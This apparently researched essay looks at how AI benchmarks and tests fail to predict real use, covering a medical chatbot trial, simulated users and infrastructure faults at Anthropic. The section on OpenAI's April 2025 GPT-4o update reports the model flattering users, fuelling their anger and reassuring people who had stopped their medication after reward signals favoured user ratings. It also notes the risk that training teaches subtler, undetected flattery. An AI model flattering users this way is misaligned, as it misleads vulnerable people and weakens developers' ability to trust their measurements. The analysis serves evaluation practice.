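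Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the sudden jumps in measured ability as models grow. Tests usually count a sum as wrong if any digit is wrong. When the researchers gave credit for nearly correct answers, arithmetic scores improved gradually with model size.

A task with ten steps shows how this happens. Assume that all ten must be right and that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others:

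| Accuracy at each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 60% to 70% barely changes the final score, while raising it from 80% to 95% takes the score from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the final scores might think the model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as a typical person needed. If a level takes a person 10 moves, successive models that would need 80, 60, 40, 20 and 10 moves would score 0%, 0%, 6%, 25% and 100%. The scores would not show the improvement from 80 moves to 60.

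This may account for part of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, but probably not all of it. Before the launch, ARC Prize, which designed the test, expected models to need many more moves than people even on games they could solve. Instead it found that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A model's success at working out the rules seems to be closer to all-or-nothing than the number of moves it needs.

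Using the method in the 2023 reply, developers can measure the accuracy of each step in small models, extend the trend, and calculate the chance that every step is right. However, this calculation magnifies any error in the forecast. If a developer forecasts 95% accuracy per step and the true figure is anywhere between 93% and 97%, the chance of completing ten steps correctly is between 48% and 74%. Customers need every step to be right, because a single mistake may make the whole task fail.

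More recently, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only a minority of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. A forecaster also has to assume which harness the model will run in. Astra's training was the same in both of ARC Prize's tests, so a forecast based on training alone could not have accounted for the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%.

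## A medical trial in which people did worse than the model alone

In an ordinary chat, much of what reaches the model depends on what the user types and leaves out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Oxford that tested how well people do when they consult a language model about symptoms. Working alone, three models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they did worse than people who relied on their usual sources.

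### Ten written patients

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The scenarios were new, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two scenarios. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms at home and choose the health service they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They also had to name the conditions they had in mind, and this answer counted as correct if at least one condition matched the doctors' list.

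The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups each had a chat window connected to one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and didn't know which one they were using. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

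This is how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

| Model | Model working alone | During the conversation | In the participant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Command R+ had the lowest score when tested alone and the highest in conversation, though the differences in conversation could be due to chance. A company that picked a model by its score from the tests without users would have had no reason to expect better conversations from Llama 3.

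The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group than in the chatbot groups, which implies a success rate of roughly 45% for the control group. The models alone chose the right health service 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as the chatbot groups on this choice, and guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

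In a summary on their institute's website, Bean and colleagues write that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The trial supports this claim for naming the condition but not for deciding what to do about it, because the chatbots made no clear difference to that decision.

### Where the right answer got lost

The table shows that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned relevant conditions in about 69% of conversations with participants, compared with 95% of their attempts alone, so they evidently often didn't receive the information they needed. When a model did mention a relevant condition, the participant went on to name it in at most about half of conversations.

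The scoring may exaggerate the overall gap between models and people. A model that lists five conditions has five chances to match the doctors' list, while participants listed 1.33 on average. The choice of health service allows only one answer, and the gap there was at least about 12 points, which is much smaller but still substantial.

To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three would have pointed towards gallstones.

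Two participants given the scenario about bleeding around the brain described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The researchers present this as an example of inconsistency, but sudden onset is an important warning sign, so there was some reason for the answers to differ. Still, the symptoms both participants described were alarming on their own, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

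The models also made many mistakes. In two conversations, the model picked out a minor phrase in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", and wrote about that. In two others, the model first gave the right answer, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. One model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Some participants noticed such mistakes and steered the conversation back.

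The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". It isn't very surprising that participants struggled to choose, because people who could tell a good diagnosis from a bad one would have less need of a chatbot.

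### Exam questions and simulated patients

A developer could not have replaced the trial's 1,298 participants with medical exam questions, because a model's score on the questions about a condition had almost no relation to how well participants did with that model on the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a collection drawn from licensing exams, choosing those that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

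An exam question contains the relevant facts and usually asks for one answer from a short list. A model can do well on such questions without being any good at finding out what a patient has left out or explaining why one suggestion is more likely than another.

A more realistic substitute is a simulated patient. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge who consults another model, then answers the same two questions. They ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario.

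The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right health service or all ten chose the wrong one. A developer who saw only these results would conclude that the product's behaviour was highly predictable and that they knew which illnesses it could handle.

That list would have been a poor guide to how real participants did. If simulated patients using GPT-4o did 10 points better at choosing a service in one scenario than in another, real participants did only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, the simulated scores had no relation to the real ones. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but the relation would have been much stronger if simulated patients were a useful substitute for real participants.

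Several differences probably contribute. The simulated patient has the entire scenario in its context and can repeat any part of it, whereas a person remembers some of it and types what seems important. The simulated patients were all the same model with the same instructions, while about 60 people with different habits tried each combination. Some asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which were likely to get narrow answers. One person deliberately held back a symptom to check the model's suggestions against it later. A model instructed to have no medical knowledge still has it, so it may pick out the right diagnosis from the suggestions, which real participants often couldn't do.

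Researchers have since found similar differences between simulated users and people outside medicine, using the τ-bench customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with results from people in four countries, simulation underestimated agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. It was least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English, so a developer relying on it would know least about how the product works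 for those speakers.

Newer simulators imitate some of this variety. The one in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets whether a patient's first message discloses little, some or all of the relevant information, using probabilities based on nearly 11,000 real conversations with chatbots. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) keeps the medical facts of each case fixed but varies the patient's trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information. Simulated patients still vary only in the ways their designers provided for, and a designer might not have anticipated the participant who withheld a symptom as a test. Developers also can't know how well a simulator predicts real behaviour until they compare it with real people.

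### Newer models and real symptoms

The Oxford trial used models that are now more than two years old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but this can't help much with naming conditions, because the old models already named them in 95% of cases when given the full scenario. To raise users' 34.5%, a newer model would have to ask better questions or explain its suggestions better. It may well do both, though Bean and colleagues point out that higher test scores could also widen the gap between the model alone and the model with a user.

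Models have more room to improve at choosing the right level of care, and newer products don't necessarily do it well even when tested without a user. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports results for a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers gave it 60 written cases in 16 variations each. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

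Participants in the Oxford trial earned £2.25 each and weren't ill. Someone with a real headache would presumably describe it more carefully. However, the control group earned the same and did better at naming conditions, so lack of effort can't easily explain the poor results with chatbots. The effect of using invented cases is harder to judge. A real patient can say where it hurts without having it written down for her, but she also doesn't start with a clear description of her symptoms checked by three doctors.

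Google has since tested chatbots on people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) recruited users of the Fitbit app, of whom 13,917 completed a conversation about their own symptoms. The study randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead, as in an ordinary chat. The other four first interviewed the user, asking questions such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse, and then gave a final list of possible diagnoses.

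The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that participants later reported from a doctor or other clinician. Accuracy was about 28% higher on average for the four interviewing versions than for the version that let the user lead. Following a doctor's standard questions was not significantly different from letting the chatbot choose its own. The right diagnosis was among the top five suggestions in 78% of cases with the standard questions and 72% with the chatbot's own. Interviewing therefore seems to recover much of the first loss in the Oxford trial. It also makes the product easier to predict, since the result depends less on whether the user mentions the right symptom.

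Users seem willing to answer the questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two assistants, one of which actively asked for missing details. Participants rated that one as more helpful and better suited to their situation. (The study measured what they preferred, not whether the answers were right.)

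These results don't cover everyone who might use such a product. Only 1,228 of the Fitbit participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some had lived with a chronic illness for years and knew exactly what to mention. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) could check outcomes more thoroughly in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. They had 100 patients at a Boston clinic talk to AMIE, another Google system, before an urgent appointment, while a doctor watched every conversation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, and its first suggestion was right for 56%.

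The Boston study excluded pregnant patients, mental health problems and anyone without a computer or similar device. Even so, two people had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the problem recorded for their appointment, and a written test case would be unlikely to include such a patient. The study also had no control group, and the patients' own doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the diagnoses that the researchers later used to judge it.

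*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a larger trial, with 2,069 patients, in which a purpose-built chatbot shortened specialist consultations from 4.4 minutes to 3.1. The specialists also rated the coordination of care much higher. Patients who used the chatbot alone did as well as those helped by staff, so people can evidently use a medical chatbot on their own if it is built for one job.

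But in the Boston study and the specialist trial, a doctor made the decision using the chatbot's output, and the Fitbit researchers scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses rather than what users concluded from it. None of the three studies shows whether patients can now pick the right suggestion by themselves, and their failure to do so caused the second loss in the Oxford trial. Repeating that trial with current models that interview the user would show how much of each loss remains.

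Medical training seems to help people use a model's suggestions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. These students also worked from written cases, so the format alone can't be why the Oxford participants did badly.

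Help with a diagnosis doesn't always improve the patient's health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients, in which some clinicians had help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients and 2.0% of the other patients, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Failures were rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

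### What people infer from one good answer

Users also decide which questions to ask a model based partly on how it has done before. This approach works reasonably well with people, since someone who can solve a university physics problem can almost certainly do long division, but the same inference can fail with language models.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such inferences. In each one, a person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that did.

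They then looked for cases where a correct answer had raised people's expectations and a real model, Llama 2, got the next question wrong. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a sum wrong. It correctly identified what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but not which act was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a son's games for skipping school. Another pair of almost identical questions described footballers swapping positions, and the model gave the right position for Claire but not for Alice.

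Because of such mistakes, a more capable model can give worse results if its failures are harder to predict. In an example adapted from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user soon learns to ask the first model only for arithmetic, and it gets everything right. After seeing the second model solve an advanced problem, she assumes it can do basic calculus too, uses it equally for all three subjects, and gets wrong answers a third of the time.

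Vafa and colleagues found some evidence of this in real models. GPT-4 was the most capable of the eight models they tested, but it matched people's expectations worst for a user who relies on a model only when she is at least 99% sure of its answer. The differences were very small, however, and the researchers predicted people's expectations with a statistical model instead of asking them about each case. Llama 2 and GPT-4 are also long out of date.

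Similar surprises still occur in newer products. Alexa+ carried out five of Tuohy's commands at once but failed to manage her bathroom fan.

Users' own experience with a product is good evidence only if they can tell whether it worked. Tuohy could see that the fan was still running, but a person who asks about a headache may have no way to check the answer. In the Oxford trial, participants who had used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming the condition, yet they were more likely to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

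## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that passed its tests

Users' satisfaction with GPT-4o also misled its developer, OpenAI. In April 2025 the company tried a new version on a small number of ChatGPT users, who liked it, and then released it to everyone. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, explains in unusual detail how the company tests a chatbot before release and how this update passed those tests.

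Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with users and flatter them whether or not they are right. OpenAI says the April update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation, that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, ChatGPT also reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

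### What each test could show

OpenAI's engineers make an update by trying many small changes separately, combining the promising ones in a single model, and testing that model in several ways.

**Offline evaluations** run the model on a fixed set of inputs, without real users. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Because engineers can give the old and new versions the same questions, these tests are good at detecting a drop in a skill they measure. The April update generally did well on them, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, and a model can flatter users without losing marks for mathematics.

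A fixed set of questions also leaves out what ChatGPT remembers about a particular person. OpenAI found that this memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) points out that testing for this would require invented users with invented histories, and that no collection of them could cover all normal use.

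In hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. They can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for, but a few people can't tell from their own chats how often it will occur among hundreds of millions of users. Some testers of the April 2025 update said the model "felt" slightly off.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the people who approved the release had a more specific warning than OpenAI describes.

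OpenAI's **safety evaluations**, which can block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone who wants help hurting others, but also covered questions about suicide and health. For its most advanced models and for risky new products, the company adds red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It doesn't say whether anyone red-teamed this update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the update was one of a handful of candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A test built around attackers would probably miss a user who has stopped taking her medication and wants to hear that she did the right thing, because she isn't attacking the model.

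In an A/B test, some users get a new version while others keep the old one, and the developer compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies users preferred, and how much they used ChatGPT. Of the candidate versions, the one known inside the company as HH did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI couldn't tell from these figures whether they came back because the replies were useful or because they were flattering.

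### How ratings changed the training

OpenAI traces the fault to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies, software scores them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which may cover whether a reply is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

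For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the training software scores two replies to the question about the cereal café:

| | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
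| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| User ratings | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training favours the frank reply when ratings make up 20% of the score, and the flattering one when they make up 40%. Suppose two engineers each make a change that adds 20 points to the weight of user ratings. Each tests the change alone and sees no problem, but the model that combines them learns to flatter. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone, but together may have led the model to flatter users.

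This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published the experiment that would confirm it, training the same model again without the new signal. It also isn't clear exactly what was new about the signal, because *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from 29 April, describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company trains its models.

People have good reasons to rate a flattering reply highly. Lambert quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who rates a reply also wrote the prompt. Someone who has spent a month planning a café has more reason than a stranger to like a reply that says the plan "has potential".

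### Why the A/B test agreed

If users tend to prefer flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and an A/B test that counts ratings then scores the new model higher. A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would only have given OpenAI a more precise measure of the preference that caused the fault.

Averages also hide rare harm. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 600 slightly prefer the new version, 390 slightly prefer the old one, and the new version encourages the other 10 to do something dangerous. The new version wins easily even if all 10 complain, and they may well give it a thumbs-up instead.

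It is less obvious why the public reaction was so much worse than the test results. Most people may still have liked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it, and Lambert wonders whether it was a better assistant for most purposes but useless for personal reflection and debate. Another possibility is that people in an A/B test don't usually know they have a new version, so each may take an absurd compliment for a one-off. After the release, users could see from each other's posts that it kept happening.

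### The decision to release

OpenAI released the update after favourable offline results and a favourable A/B test, although some testers were uneasy. It later called the decision "the wrong call". Willison (2025) considers it the company's biggest mistake. Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to look at, and says models often feel odd in ways that are very hard to pin down.

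The testers seem to have been right about this update, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they had disliked an update that turned out to be fine. Suppose that 5 updates in 100 have a serious personality fault, and that testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would then object to 4 faulty updates and 19 sound ones. An update they objected to would have about a 17% chance of a serious fault, and a company that cancelled all such updates would lose nearly five sound ones for each faulty one it stopped.

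However, a 17% chance of a serious fault is high for a product that 500 million people were using every week, and would easily justify a few more days of testing. If the testers were worried that the model flattered people, the A/B results shouldn't have reassured anyone either, because a flattering model would be expected to get high ratings.

Lambert says that a surprising number of respected people in AI think OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose, but he regards it as a mistake in training and testing. Incentives can still influence which mistakes a company catches. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. A company using this measure will quickly see a problem if an accidental change drives users away, but will see an improvement if the change attracts them.

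### A partial rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night its engineers tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT's software puts in the model's context. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* describes the April update as continuing a steady trend. The March version had improved at mathematics, science and coding, so OpenAI didn't go back to an earlier one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT went on echoing some people's delusions through the spring and summer, so removing one update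 evidently didn't solve the problem.

A/B tests are poor at catching a gradual change like this because they compare each version only with another recent one. Suppose a model gives flattering answers to 10% of questions, and each update adds 3 percentage points. After five updates the figure is 25%, though no single comparison showed a large jump, and users may have preferred the newer version every time. If the company had set a fixed limit of 15%, the second update would have exceeded it.

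### What OpenAI did next

In its May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good. It said it would also give more weight to hands-on testing, publish each update's known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, as Amazon did with Alexa+.

By August 2025, OpenAI had built a test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fixed set of messages that resemble real ones and might draw out flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145 on the test and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, a 64% reduction (lower is better). In early A/B tests, OpenAI then measured sycophancy in a random sample of real replies and found that it was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying ones. The offline test was therefore a fairly good predictor of the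 change in real use.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward during GPT-5's training, which makes these results harder to interpret. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that removing the most blatant flattery was a large improvement but warns that training against it may teach a model to flatter in ways people don't notice. If the scoring software can't recognise subtle flattery, the score will fall whether the model has become more honest or only flatters more subtly.

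Evidence from outside the company is therefore more useful. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions research from City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and a study by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. ChatGPT still showed some agreeableness in a much smaller check, described in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. When the reviewer claimed that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT agreed "with part of that". It replied "Broadly, yes" when she made the opposite claim in a new conversation.

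OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduces tests for a related problem, emotional reliance, which means unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

Some users did not want a less flattering chatbot. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many complained of losing the rapport they had built with the old model, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model in February 2026, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports. A sycophancy test can measure how often a model flatters people, but someone still has to decide how much flattery is too much, and customers disagree.

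### Failures that nobody has imagined

Critics of OpenAI's response objected that adding a test after each failure, as the company did for flattery, catches only the failures it has already thought of, and the next one may be different.

This later happened in a much sillier form after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, when its models began to mention goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and that OpenAI traced the habit to a selectable "Nerdy" personality. A reward signal in that personality's training had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. Nerdy replies were only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent in them as in other replies. Later training had also spread the habit to the other personalities.

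OpenAI presumably had no test for how often its models mentioned goblins. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, an investigation into the cause began only after the company and some users noticed a further rise in these mentions following the release of GPT-5.4. By then, OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that employees who tried GPT-5.5 in the company's coding assistant noticed the goblins immediately.

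The employees' discovery supports the critics, but it also suggests a partial answer to them, since people who talk to a model can notice faults they weren't looking for. A developer could also use software to give the old and new versions the same 10,000 prompts and list the words whose frequency changed most. "Goblin" would appear near the top even if nobody had thought to check for it. Many harmless changes would appear too, so someone would have to read the list. OpenAI's later practice of replaying real conversations with a new model before release has a similar advantage, because users' requests cover more than a test designer would think of.

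The criticism fits the goblins better than the flattery, because OpenAI had thought of sycophancy well before April 2025. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and the company had discussed the risk in connection with GPT-4o. Its researchers were studying related problems, but that work was not part of the launch process. One remedy is to write at least one test for every fault the Model Spec discourages, which does not require anyone to imagine new faults.

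### Whether a test would have caught it

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had a test, but asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what it would have shown. A simple test would probably have been enough to detect the crude flattery of the April update. If OpenAI had given 100 bad business ideas to both versions, and the old one had praised 10 and the new one 40, the difference would have been far too large to be luck. The experiment would have taken less than a day. OpenAI would not have had to invent the method, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

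Other forms of sycophancy are harder to test for. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) notes that existing evaluations mostly use single questions, checking, for example, whether a model accepts a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5. Such a test may miss a model that corrects the user at first but gives in after an hour of argument. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

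The April failure is therefore weak evidence that language models are unpredictable in principle. OpenAI didn't know how much more the update would flatter people because its launch process didn't measure this, though it could have done so before the release. Even then, it would have learned only how often the model flattered people, not whether a particular user would get a frank answer about her café.

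## The drop in Claude's quality in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers, even though the models had kept the same names. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, attributes the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

### Three faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. It sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and aims for equally good answers everywhere.

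The earliest fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured some servers to let its Sonnet 4 model accept a context of up to a million tokens (short pieces of text), a feature it was preparing to release. From 5 August, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain why the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread across machines accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

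On 25 August, Anthropic also misconfigured servers that use Google's chips. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to pieces of text that rarely belong. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious error.

The remaining fault was in how the software chose each piece of text. Before drawing a piece at random, it discards the very improbable ones. Claude is too large for one chip, so ranking the pieces requires comparing results from dozens of chips. Anthropic saved time with an approximate method that was supposed to be imprecise only about the least probable pieces. Sometimes it dropped the most probable piece. Suppose a model is completing "turn the kitchen light" and gives "on" a probability of 96%, "off" 3% and everything else 1%. If the software drops "on", the chance of "off" rises to 75%.

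In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they wrote a workaround. They later traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that rounded numbers differently. On 26 August 2025 they fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in the approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This fault appeared only with certain models and batch sizes, so the same request could work once and fail the next time. Its behavior also changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

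| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September and reached all servers by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Most probable piece lost | Haiku 3.5 | 26 August to 4 September |
| Most probable piece lost | Possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 26 August; Opus 3 fixed on 12 September |

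The faults barely affected customers who used Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Amazon's service sent at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers and Google's sent less than 0.0004%, and the other two faults didn't affect either service. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

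Some of them fared much worse than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 20-message conversation with Claude, and 5% of all the messages go to a wrong server and get bad answers. If those messages are spread at random, about 640 people get at least one bad answer, and most of those get only one or two. If whole conversations go to the wrong server, 50 people get 20 bad answers each and the other 950 get none. The 950 would tell the 50, correctly, that Claude was working fine for them.

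### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It admits that these tests didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if Claude writes a faulty line of code but corrects it after running the program, it still gets full marks on a test that checks only the finished program.

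The tests were also noisy. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, but only 40% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, its score falls to 79.7%. Nobody would notice that drop on a test of 1,000 questions, where chance alone can move the score 2.5 points up or down. In the worst hour, the score would have fallen to about 74%. A test could detect that, but only if its questions were routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service to catch faults like this one.

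Some people complain about Claude every week, so at first the extra complaints looked like ordinary variation. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints harder to interpret. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the routing change, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the two because the change had seemed routine.

Reading the affected conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can do so, especially if users haven't submitted the conversations as feedback. Amazon's engineers could read Pogue's history with Alexa+ because he had agreed to it, whereas someone who only posts that Claude has got worse hasn't given Anthropic any conversations to examine.

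Anthropic was too optimistic about the repairs even after it found the causes. On 9 September its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the routing fault and the Haiku fault as resolved. On 12 September the company added that the Haiku fault had also affected Opus 3. The corrected routing didn't reach all of Amazon's service until 18 September.

Anthropic also developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, added a check for stray characters, and began building tools to investigate complaints while protecting users' privacy. It replaced the approximate ranking method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. The company warned that the exact method might slightly change which improbable pieces are kept, so the fix itself could alter some customers' results.

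### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code increased again in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), from 23 April, found three causes, all of them in the harness:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users said they would rather have the better answers, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
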